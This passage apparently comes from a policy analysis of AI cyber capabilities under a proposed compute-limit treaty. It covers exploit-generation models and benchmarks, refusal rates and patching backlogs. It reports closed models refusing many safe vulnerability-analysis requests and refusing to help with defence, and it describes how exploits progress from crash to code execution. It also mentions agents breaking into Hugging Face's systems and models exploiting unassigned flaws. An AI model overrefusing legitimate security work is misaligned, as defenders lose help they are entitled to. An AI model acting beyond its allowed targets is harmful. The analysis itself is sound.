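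VulnLLM-R identified flaws in single functions more accurately than both models it had learned from, and more accurately than two commercial models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nie and colleagues then gave it a scaffold that fetches related functions and tested it on five projects prepared for the AI Cyber Challenge. The commercial models found more of the bugs in the web server nginx, but they raised many more false alarms. In the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, which had two known bugs in the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions. With its scaffold, VulnLLM-R also found 15 zero-days in current versions of five popular projects.

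Additional training with reinforcement learning made the model worse, apparently because it could avoid a penalty more easily by calling code safe than by naming the exact type of flaw.

### A model trained to write exploits

In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, other Cisco researchers (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to draft exploits for known vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalog. The model receives a description of the flaw along with security advisories, so it doesn't have to find the bug itself.

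The training set covered more than 4,500 vulnerabilities. Each example averaged about 9,000 tokens, including an exploit that a stronger model had rewritten and the reasoning behind it. The best run made ten passes over the set, or about 400 million tokens in total, which would take an estimated 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP. This is about one five-hundredth of the reporting line, and 16 H100s would finish it in 20 minutes at the draft's rate. The run actually used less compute than this, because the group froze the original parameters and trained only a small set of added ones. However, the estimate excludes the runs in which the group tried many other settings.

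Fine-tuning raised the model's average score from 6.58 to 9.38 out of 26 on 46 vulnerabilities that allow remote code execution, which means running commands on somebody else's machine. The best of the 17 general models in the study, o3, scored 16.96. On 22 path-traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, fine-tuning lowered the model's score from 13.53 to 10.18. Chen and colleagues suspect that these simpler attacks depend more on memorized patterns.

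Attack skill also improved less than the total gain on remote code execution suggests, because 1.15 of the 2.80 points gained were for avoiding damage and documenting the code. Accuracy in targeting the flaw rose only from 0.77 to 1.03 out of 5. Nobody ran the exploits, which GPT-5.2 graded by comparing them with published ones. The study is therefore weak evidence that this kind of training produces working exploits, though it is good evidence that the training takes few resources.

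### What a FLOP limit would catch

None of the specialized models comes near the reporting threshold. The largest training run with usable figures produced Foundation-Sec-8B, an older Cisco model for general security work. Converge Digest's *Cisco launches open source cybersecurity AI model* puts its training data at 5 billion tokens, which implies 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. In a much smaller run in July 2026, emiluzelac retrained Antares-1B for WordPress plugins with 584 examples on one desktop machine. This took less than 10^17 FLOP and raised F1 on plugins outside the training set from 0.267 to 0.326.

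| Training run | Source of the data | Estimated FLOP | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares-1B, retrained for WordPress | emiluzelac | under 10^17 | No approval needed |
| VulnLLM-R, one pass | Nie and colleagues | at most 1.7 × 10^19 | No approval needed |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on exploits | Chen and colleagues | 1.9 × 10^19 | No approval needed |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Converge Digest | 2.4 × 10^20 | No approval needed |
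| 100 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Illustration | 6 × 10^22 | Report and approval |
| A new model the size of DeepSeek-R1's run | MIRI | about 4 × 10^24 | Banned |

Scaffolds require no training and can still add a good deal of capability. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) describes one that plans an attack from a public description, writes a proof-of-concept exploit and uses the result of each attempt to improve the next. In tests on 617 real vulnerabilities from two collections, the scaffold reproduced 82.9% of those in one and 54.3% of those in the other, beating the best existing system by 11.3% and 20.4%. It worked well with several base models.

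The limits would mainly restrict new base models, the general models that developers start from. Even small base models would be affected, because developers typically train them on trillions of tokens. A new model with 3 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would take 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP and need approval. One with 8 billion parameters would exceed the ban at about 21 trillion tokens. A security company could therefore keep fine-tuning Granite or Qwen freely, but training a better base model to replace them would require approval or might be banned.

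The draft's research rules could restrict small security models more than its FLOP limits do. Part of Antares's success came from a new training method that helps a model recognize when different terminal outputs serve the same purpose, such as two lists of search results. After the first stage of training, the method raised the smallest model's F1 from 0.021 to 0.108. It might well improve any agent that works in a terminal, which could bring it under Article VIII.

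Antares also got better at work outside security. On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark built from ordinary bug reports, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 66.5 out of 100 for finding the files that needed changes. A 14-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained specifically for this task scored 68.6. Vijay and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning taught a reusable way of searching code. But they report no score for the original Granite models, and their first training stage included ordinary code search, so it is unclear how much the security training contributed. On a separate test of tool use, the 1-billion-parameter model's score on tasks with several steps rose from 16.9 to 40.8, while its overall score barely changed. Inspectors could therefore find evidence both for and against calling such a model "narrow".

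### How far cyber skill depends on the base model

If specialized training could make up for a weak base model, a freeze on large training runs would do little to slow progress in cyber capabilities. It seems to make up for a lot when the task is locating vulnerable files. Antares-3B scored three times as high as GPT-OSS-120B, which generated much of its training data. Base model size mattered most among the smallest models. With the same training, F1 rose from 0.135 at 350 million parameters to 0.209 at 1 billion, but only to 0.223 at 3 billion. GPT-5.5 kept its lead on very large projects, which Vijay and colleagues think require more reasoning about how the code fits together.

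Judging whether a function is vulnerable depends more clearly on the base model. When Nie and colleagues repeated their training with the newer Qwen3-8B in place of Qwen2.5-7B, F1 rose from 0.730 to 0.798 on Python and from 0.601 to 0.649 on C and C++, though it fell slightly on Java. An older but larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, reached 0.683 on C and C++. The group attributes the newer model's advantage to better pretraining on code and to the reasoning ability it already had. A freeze would cut off these gains, which developers of security tools now get from each new generation of base models without paying for the pretraining.

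Dependence on the base model looks strongest for exploits. Chen and colleagues tested two larger Qwen3 models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, on remote code execution without any exploit training. These models scored 10.44 and 12.21, while the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 9.38. Larger models did not always do better, since the 14-billion-parameter version scored slightly below the untrained 8-billion one. The group did not fine-tune the larger models, so it is unclear how much specialized training would add to a strong base model.

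Nobody has measured how much a freeze would slow cyber capabilities overall. A freeze would probably have the least effect on routine searches for known types of flaw, where small models and scaffolds still have room to improve. Developers could also keep these models current, because retraining them on newly disclosed vulnerabilities costs little. The effect would probably be larger on writing exploits and finding bugs that span a large codebase, where general frontier models have made the most striking advances. Chen and colleagues cite Claude Mythos Preview's discovery of thousands of vulnerabilities.

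After a freeze, developers could still post-train such models with up to 10^23 FLOP. For a model like DeepSeek-R1, that is about 2.5% of the original training compute. It is also more than 5,000 times what Chen and colleagues used, and no one has published a test of what that much security training would do for a frontier model. The point at which cyber capabilities level off would depend heavily on the date of the freeze, because every frontier model released before then could still be specialized afterwards.

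## From finding a bug to exploiting it

Limits on computation would not cover most specialized cyber models, so governments worried about attack tools would have to regulate what developers train those models to do. The most natural rule would let developers train models to find bugs but restrict training them to write exploits. Some companies already apply a similar rule to their users. Anthropic lets users search source code for vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 5, but filters block requests to generate exploits, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*. The rule could work in a treaty only if developers could train a model to find bugs without also teaching it to write exploits, and if inspectors could tell whether a given output counts as finding a bug or exploiting it.

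### What lies between a crash and an exploit

A crash shows only that some input makes the program fail. If the flaw corrupts memory, an attacker who wants to run commands on the machine usually has to control the fault, so that the program reads or writes at a chosen place instead of failing at random. The attacker then turns that control into a primitive, a reusable operation such as writing any value to any address. They also have to get past the system's protections. For example, operating systems load programs at random addresses, so an attacker who can write anywhere still has to find the useful targets.

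OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes one such flaw, CVE-2026-15903, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI found it with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.6 Sol trained for security work. V8 speeds up a page's code by compiling it and leaving out checks that seem unnecessary. The compiler wrongly skipped a check when it converted values to integers, so an undefined value could turn into a very large number. If the code then used that number as a position in an array, the compiler could assume that the position was valid and omit the bounds check too. As with the missing length check in the server example, the program could then access memory it shouldn't.

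A defender could stop at that point, since a page that triggers the bad access is enough to prove the bug and test a patch. An attacker could go on to read and overwrite other objects' memory, which would give them a primitive. But V8 confines those objects to a sandboxed area of memory, and escaping it generally takes a second vulnerability. GPT-5.6-Cyber also found one, and the two together would let a malicious page run its own machine code. The attacker would still be inside Chrome's outer sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. OpenAI reported its findings to Google, which fixed the flaw.

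The second vulnerability is already a problem for the proposed rule, because getting past a protection often requires finding another bug. A system that writes exploits for well-defended software therefore has to be good at finding bugs too.

Other flaws need hardly any of this work. Some web applications, for example, pass a visitor's text to the operating system as a command. A tester who makes such a server run a harmless command has in effect written the exploit, because an attacker only needs to change the command.

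### Exploit generators before language models

Researchers automated parts of this work long before language models could help. A group at Carnegie Mellon University that included David Brumley published AEG (automatic exploit generation) in 2011 and Mayhem in 2012. Both systems relied on symbolic execution. They looked for a path through the program to a memory error, then used a solver to search for an input that would follow that path and make the error redirect the program to code of the attacker's choice. AEG needed the source code, while Mayhem worked on compiled programs. A later version of Mayhem won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016.

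In these systems, finding a bug and exploiting it were two steps of one calculation, but the method did not generalize well. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tools often assumed a particular class of flaw, a known memory layout or disabled protections. Chen and colleagues add that tools made for one type of vulnerability rarely worked on another.

### What current models can exploit

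Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of 898 tasks from real vulnerabilities, with 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and a proof of concept (PoC) that triggers it. It has two hours to turn the PoC into an exploit that runs code without authorization. To prove success, it has to retrieve a secret that only such code could reach, and another model checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

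With the main protections switched off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 and the older GPT-5.4 on 54. The other four models succeeded on 15 or fewer. These totals understate the models' skill because some of the flaws cannot lead to code execution. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, cites the benchmark authors' estimate that 60–70% of the flaws can. By that estimate, Mythos Preview exploited 25–29% of the exploitable flaws.

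Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with standard protections switched on. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21 and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. The other models had none. Most exploits that a model can write in two hours would therefore fail against a properly configured system, but the best models can already get past some widely used defenses.

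Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, measured how far models get in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8. They kept every protection that real users have and gave the models the patch for each flaw, so the models did not have to find the flaws themselves. Each model had three attempts per flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt. Software checked for 16 separate capabilities, from running the flawed code to executing code of the attacker's choice. For three of the nine models, the table gives the number of flaws on which each model reached each stage.

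| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the bug | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Builds a primitive inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Reads, writes or locates memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirects the program | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Runs code of its choice | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In May 2026, the eight publicly available models could trigger bugs in V8 but rarely exploit them. Four rarely managed to build a primitive, and the other four built primitives but almost never escaped the sandbox. GPT-5.5 did reach code execution on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, exploited 18 flaws at an average cost of $204 per attempt, or about $1,400 per exploited flaw once failed attempts are counted. For each of these flaws, Google offers $10,000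 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit.

The gap did not last. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench by September. Because the model might have seen the benchmark's older flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August. On this test, Astra achieved code execution much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. The test was meant to measure exploitation of known flaws, but Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit.

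### Whether the two skills come apart

Epoch AI's review, published in June 2026, gives some evidence that finding and exploiting bugs are separate skills. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Its advance in discovery was harder to establish. At 21 organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic gave selected companies access to the model. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs on that budget. In curl, which other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four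 false alarms.

Claude Opus 5 has the opposite profile, with strong discovery and weaker exploitation. In Anthropic's results, listed by the security company MindFort, Opus 5 caused at least a basic crash in 79.4% of targets from a set of open-source projects, almost the same as the 80% for the more capable Claude Mythos 5. But it fully exploited only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks, SecurityWeek reports, so this is probably the best available evidence that a developer can advance one skill while holding back the other.

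This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the gap between the two models shrinks on other tests. Opus 5 produced full exploits in 52.4% of trials on flaws in the Firefox browser, against 88.4% for Mythos 5, and reached an average of 10.14 capabilities on ExploitBench, against 10.80. Opus 5 is also cheaper and generally less capable, which could explain part of the difference. It had no offensive training, yet it did far better than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which according to Anthropic exploited the flaws only twice in several hundred attempts on the same version of Firefox. General improvements in the model seem to have given it most of the exploitation skill that Anthropic chose not to train.

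Training a model specifically for exploitation has also had uneven effects. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym than GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it came from, but worse on ExploitBench with the standard 300 turns. OpenAI found that the ExploitBench gap narrowed when both models had 600 turns, and noted that the specialized model tends to use more tokens.

In practice, a model working on an exploit can also find other bugs to use instead. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret on 90 further tasks through a flaw other than the one it had been given, and Mythos Preview did so on 69. Usually the model found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the original one. In rarer cases it concluded that the original was not exploitable and searched for new bugs, in a few instances by fuzzing the program.

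Finding bugs also depends on the ability to exploit them. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at exploitation, because a working exploit confirms that a suspected flaw is real. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks reported that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix. A defensive system barred from writing exploits would leave its users with more unconfirmed reports and less idea of which ones are urgent.

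A developer can therefore build a model that is better at finding bugs than at exploiting them, but the model would still have some ability to exploit them, and the gap is probably temporary. If a rule exempted training for discovery, the models trained under it would in time also be able to write exploits, because they would get better at understanding code.

### Four levels of proof

The second condition for the rule is that inspectors can classify outputs. The most direct test of this is *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli et al., 2026), a benchmark from November 2026. It divides the work on each of 430 known vulnerabilities into three phases, for a total of 1,290 separate requests. In the analysis phase, the model receives source code and has to find and explain a flaw. In the proof-of-concept (PoC) phase, it also receives a description of the vulnerability and has to produce a minimal demonstration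 of it. In the exploit phase, it has to use the flaw to do something unauthorized, such as running its own code or retrieving private information.

Saebo and colleagues treat analysis as safe and exploits as risky. For proofs of concept, they devised a four-level score that estimates how much work would remain before someone could use a correct, minimal one in an attack.

| Level | What a minimal PoC provides | Example | Tasks |
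|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof that the bug is real; exploiting it would take major new research | An overlong folder path crashes the text editor Notepad++ | 99 |
| 2 | Limited control that helps with later exploitation | A flaw in Chrome lets a web page corrupt some memory | 58 |
| 3 | A strong primitive that still needs engineering | A server sends requests to internal services on an attacker's behalf | 80 |
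| 4 | Unauthorized access, or something that needs only a changed command or file name | A server runs a visitor's text as a command | 193 |

The score is separate from the usual severity ratings, which measure how much damage a vulnerability could cause. A severe flaw can still have a level 1 PoC if exploiting it would take months of further work.

Three security researchers, with more than five years of practical experience on average, assigned the levels independently. They were instructed to imagine the least dangerous PoC that would still prove the flaw and to ignore any stated purpose, such as research. Pairs of researchers chose the same level in 52.5% of cases. Saebo and colleagues call the lower two levels safe and the upper two risky, and pairs agreed on that distinction in 82.4% of cases. Random guessing in the proportions of the final labels would have produced about 54% agreement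 on it.

The group also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.615, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, suggested 0.667 as the lowest value that supports tentative conclusions. The scores are probably good enough for comparing models over hundreds of tasks. They are much less reliable for judging a single PoC, as an inspector would have to do.

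### From PoC to exploit, level by level

To test whether the levels correspond to actual attack work, Saebo and colleagues had two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro, write exploits for 76 of the vulnerabilities. Of these, 12 were at level 1, 13 at level 2, 24 at level 3 and 27 at level 4. Each model attempted each exploit once with a working PoC in its files and once without.

At level 3, the PoC raised DeepSeek's successes from 14 to 17 out of 24 and MiMo's from 11 to 18. At level 4, it raised DeepSeek's from 15 to 26 out of 27 and MiMo's from 21 to 26. Both models also needed far fewer tokens at these levels with the PoC. Saebo and colleagues saw a jump between levels 2 and 3 and cite it as support for drawing the line there.

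The evidence at the bottom of the scale is weaker. For nine of the level 1 tasks, the group had no reference exploit, and neither model produced one. This could mean that much work remains, but some of those flaws may not be exploitable at all. DeepSeek's gain at level 3 was only three tasks, which could be luck.

The results without a PoC matter at least as much for policy. Across both models and the two upper levels, the models wrote a working exploit in 61 of 102 attempts when given only the source code and the description, and in 87 when they also had the PoC. Withholding the PoC would therefore have prevented about 30% of the successful attacks in this sample. These vulnerabilities were all public, and the models may have memorized published exploits for some of them, so the share would probably be different for new flaws.

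### How companies draw the line now

Saebo and colleagues sent all 1,290 requests to ten models, seven closed and three open-weight. They counted 587 requests as safe (the 430 analysis requests and the 157 PoC requests at levels 1 and 2) and the other 703 as risky.

Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5. They also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. All five refused every request for a PoC, even one that only crashes a program. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate of wrongful refusals because it rejected only five analysis requests. Opus 5.5 had the highest rate and rejected nearly half of the analysis requests. However, for almost all its refusals, Anthropic's system would have passed the request to the older Opus 5, so an ordinary user might still have received an answer.

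The group combined both kinds of error in one measure, the share of safe requests answered plus the share of risky requests refused, minus 1. A crude rule that answers every analysis request and refuses everything else would score 0.733. GPT-6 Astra came closest to that score, with 0.724, because it behaved almost exactly like the rule.

The two remaining closed models answered some PoC requests but were poor at telling the risk levels apart. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the lower-risk PoCs and 13% of the higher-risk ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the lower-risk PoCs (93%) than the higher-risk ones (76%). In 12 cases, the models refused only after they had left a working PoC or exploit among their files.

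Explaining the purpose of a request did not reliably reduce refusals. On a subset of 50 tasks, Saebo and colleagues added a short paragraph of context, for example that the user was a student or was testing a client's system with permission. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate on risky requests then fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%, depending on the story. Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request and refused more of the safe ones. Neither company's system could check whether the story was true.

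Filters that the companies run alongside their models accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. The refusals are therefore little evidence of what the models can do, and a rule about training would not affect the filters.

The open-weight models refused almost none of the 1,290 requests each received. MiMo refused ten, DeepSeek five and GLM 5.3 none. On the risky requests whose results the group could check automatically, the models succeeded 59% to 64% of the time. Both attackers and defenders can get around the companies' restrictions by choosing an open-weight model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026, frontier models refused to help with important parts of the defense, so Hugging Face switched to open-weight ones.

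### PoCs that defenders need

Few people would dispute that an explanation of why a function is unsafe is analysis, or that a script opening a remote connection to someone else's server is an exploit. Proofs of concept (PoCs) are harder to classify, and patching systems need them to test their patches.

A line between levels 2 and 3 would probably do little harm to systems like those in the AI Cyber Challenge. Their PoCs only had to make a test harness fail, so most would presumably be level 1 or 2. The line would interfere more with repairing web applications. If a server runs visitors' text as commands, the only direct way to test a patch is to send the server a command, which is a level 4 PoC. In CyberDualEval, 273 of the 430 vulnerabilities (63%) have PoCs above the line. The share is likely to be lower among newly found bugs, because four-fifths of the tasks come from two collections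 of flaws that people already know how to exploit. But the affected flaws include many that defenders most urgently need to fix.

Levels 2 and 3, directly on either side of the line, together contain 138 of the tasks, about a third. An inspector reviewing a developer's training data would have to classify many such cases. If the American and Chinese inspectors in MIRI's draft agreed as often as the experts in Saebo and colleagues' study, they would classify about 1,760 of every 10,000 PoCs differently, even if neither government had a reason to object.

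The line would also move over time, because the levels measure remaining work and better models reduce it. In one ExploitGym task, GPT-5.4 started from a five-line PoC that crashed only a debugging version of V8. On the normal version it caused only an ordinary error message, and an expert would probably have placed it at level 1. GPT-5.4 turned it into an exploit that ran its own code with V8's main protections switched off, but could not repeat the attack once Wang and colleagues had restored them. Stronger models have since defeated some of those protections. Inspectors who kept to the definition would therefore have to reclassify PoCs like this one as risky, and defenders would lose access to more of the tests they use for patching.

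## From finding a bug to installing the fix

The main argument for exempting bug-finding systems from a training moratorium is that they get software repaired, but finding a flaw is only the first step in a repair. For the server with the missing length check, whoever finds the flaw has to report it to the program's maintainers. A maintainer has to confirm the report, write a patch and release a new version, and everyone who runs the server then has to install it. Attackers can keep stealing passwords from any server still running the old version. AI sped up discovery so much in 2026 that the later steps now largely determine how many flaws disappear.

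### How many flaws get patched

The most detailed figures come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and about 50 partners use Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month, but the company did not say how many they had fixed. For its own scans of open-source projects, Anthropic (2026) publishes a count for each stage, with the latest figures dated November 2.

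OpenAI runs a similar program, Patch the Planet, with Trail of Bits, whose engineers check every finding and write patches. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* gives a running tally for 72 codebases.

| Stage | Anthropic, open-source scans | Trail of Bits, Patch the Planet |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 | Not published |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | 2,055 |
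| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 2,055 |
| Patches written | Not published | 679 |
| Patches merged or released | 629 | 472 |
| Patches installed by users | Not measured | Not measured |

Outside security firms found that 94% of the findings they reviewed were real, so false alarms are not Anthropic's main problem. However, the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic calls this human checking the rate-limiting step. Of the 6,009 confirmed findings, only 1,862 appear to have reached maintainers, although some of the rest are duplicates or bugs that maintainers wouldn't fix. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without the outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them.

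Patching is slower still. By November, maintainers had responded to 71% of the reports but patched only 12% of the reported flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post from May, listed 1,596 reports and 97 patches. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day, while maintainers patched about three flaws a day. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the flaws already reported, even if Anthropic sent no more.

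In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days before Anthropic publishes a bug's details, and most of that time remained. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. Finally, many maintainers were overloaded.

The first reason no longer explains much. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, only 39% of those flaws would have been patched more than five months later. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals and its count may still be missing some patches.

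In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) distrusted the early figures. He found it odd that so many dangerous flaws remained unpatched and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic does publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can later check that it has not altered the record, but they cannot tell from a fingerprint whether an undisclosed flaw is serious. The company's security partners also disagreed fairly often with Mythos Preview's severity ratings. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for 62%.

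Companies can move much faster when they repair their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that was generally available. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that the company's Codex Security tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases by June, and that users had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed. It says software had classified another 500,000 as fixed, but OpenAI does not explain how the software decided this or how many of the findings were exploitable.

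Patch the Planet has had 23% of its reported flaws fixed, almost twice Anthropic's share. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the flaws differ in severity and in how long maintainers have known about them. Maintainers accepted 70% of the patches Trail of Bits wrote and were still considering most of the rest, but two-thirds of the confirmed flaws had no patch. This suggests a shortage of people who can write and test good patches, more than of maintainers willing to accept them.

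OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber searched more than 30 million lines of Linux kernel code and identified hundreds of issues, but there is no published count of patches. The model wrote 24 exploits that raise an ordinary user's privileges and eight proofs of concept that leak information about the kernel's memory. Each is strong evidence of a real flaw, but would also be useful to an intruder until the patch reaches users.

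Google's defensive results are harder to count. In October 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its patching agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in about six months. But *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that, according to Google's threat analysts, cloud companies often fix AI-discovered flaws on their own servers without requesting an entry in the CVE catalog. Public records therefore miss some of the quickest repairs.

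### The load on maintainers

Many widely used open-source projects depend on very few people. OpenAI cites research from the Linux Foundation and Harvard that found that in 94% of the projects studied, fewer than ten people wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year.

Maintainers now receive reports from anyone with access to a capable model. Some told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and a few asked it to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design patches. A high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Trail of Bits has published maintainers' comments on its own program. Most are enthusiastic, as expected when a company chooses which comments to publish, but one maintainer said of the findings, "It will take us a while to get through them all." Another complained that AI-generated reports from other sources usually identify a real bug but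 misjudge what the project is supposed to protect against.

That complaint explains why confirmation takes so long. A function that crashes on a malformed file is a serious problem in a program that opens files from strangers, but may not matter in a tool that only reads files its owner has made. To tell the difference, someone has to know how people use the software. Trail of Bits starts each project by asking maintainers about this, then removes duplicates and corrects severity ratings before reporting anything.

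Maintainers can also remove flaws by deleting code. AI tools caught most of the bugs in recent Linux releases, according to the technology site TechSpot, but the great majority were low-priority or affected obsolete drivers and features. Earlier in 2026, the kernel's maintainers removed a batch of old drivers and the whole subsystem for ISDN, an outdated telephone technology. Deletion takes little work per bug and removes flaws in that code that nobody has found yet.

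The backlog weakens the case for exempting systems that only find flaws. Models already find more flaws than maintainers can handle, and a better model would mostly lengthen the queue. A system that confirmed reports, merged duplicates and wrote reliable patches would help more. It would need considerable skill, since even the best teams in the AI Cyber Challenge submitted a fair number of wrong patches.

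### Why owners delay installation

A released patch protects only the users who install it. Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws does not show whether users have installed the new versions. Trail of Bits counts a patch as accepted once a maintainer merges it into the project's code, which can be well before the next release.

The available data suggests that organizations are installing fixes more slowly. ThreatCluster's *AI Accelerates Vulnerability Exploitation*, a summary on a news aggregator, gives figures from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. The median time to fix a vulnerability that attackers were known to exploit had risen to 43 days, and the share of organizations that fully patched such vulnerabilities had fallen from 38% to 26%. Organizations have the most reason to fix these flaws quickly, so less urgent patches probably take longer.

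Owners have good reasons to test a patch before installing it. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin et al., 2011) examined fixes to four large operating systems and estimated that at least 15% to 24% of them were wrong in ways that affected users. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie et al., 2002) compared the risk of a faulty patch with the risk of an attack and found that the best times to install were 10 and 30 days after release, when other users had usually discovered the faulty patches. Attackers took much longer to write exploits in 2002 than they do now, so the best delay today would be shorter.

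A failed update can do more damage than many attacks. In July 2024, a faulty configuration file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. The file was meant to help CrowdStrike's software detect new attacks, not to patch a vulnerability, but the company had rushed it to all customers at once, much like an emergency patch. Releasing it to a small group first would have limited the damage.

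AI-driven discovery worsens this problem by increasing the number of patches. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expects its releases to keep growing. An IT department that spent a week testing the old number of patches now has to test less thoroughly, take longer or hire more people.

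### The dispute over bug-finding

Long before language models, researchers disagreed about whether finding bugs makes software safer. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) that the gain may be small. If a program contains very many vulnerabilities, removing a few leaves attackers with plenty. If attackers would rarely have found the same ones, most repairs prevent no attacks. Each published patch also alerts attackers to a flaw that remains in the software of users who haven't installed it.

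Suppose a program contains 1,000 equally findable flaws and attackers find 1% of them each year, or about ten. If defenders repair 100 flaws chosen at random, attackers' finds fall by 10%, to about nine a year. If the program had only 110 flaws, the same 100 repairs would cut attackers' finds by 91%. Rescorla examined vulnerability records and found no clear evidence that the supply of flaws was shrinking.

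*Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?* (2006), by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, traced vulnerabilities through seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. Ozment and Schechter found that people reported significantly fewer of the flaws dating from the first version they studied as time passed, as one would expect if repairs were leaving fewer to find. But the median flaw in this group survived at least 2.6 years, and few projects search their code as carefully as OpenBSD does.

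A decline in reports may also mean that the remaining flaws were too hard for people to find. In 2026, OpenAI's models found a flaw in OpenBSD's kernel that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. The flaw was 23 years old, so it must have entered the code around 2003, during the period that Ozment and Schechter studied.

### How the chance of rediscovery changes the value of a fix

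Rescorla's argument also depends on how often two people independently find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organization RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They estimated that after a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a typical stockpile. This understates rediscovery, because other attackers may have found some of the flaws and told nobody.

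Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a higher figure in *Taking Stock: Estimating Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017). They looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in software such as Firefox, Chrome and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% were discovered independently at least twice within a year. Most of the discoverers reported the flaws to get them fixed, so the figure is not a direct estimate of how often attackers and defenders find the same ones.

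The difference between these estimates can determine whether a repair is worthwhile. Suppose the server with the missing length check will remain in use for five years. If attackers find the flaw first, they do $700,000 of damage before it becomes public and another $300,000 afterward to owners who are slow to install the patch. If a defender finds it first, attackers do only the $300,000 of damage that follows publication.

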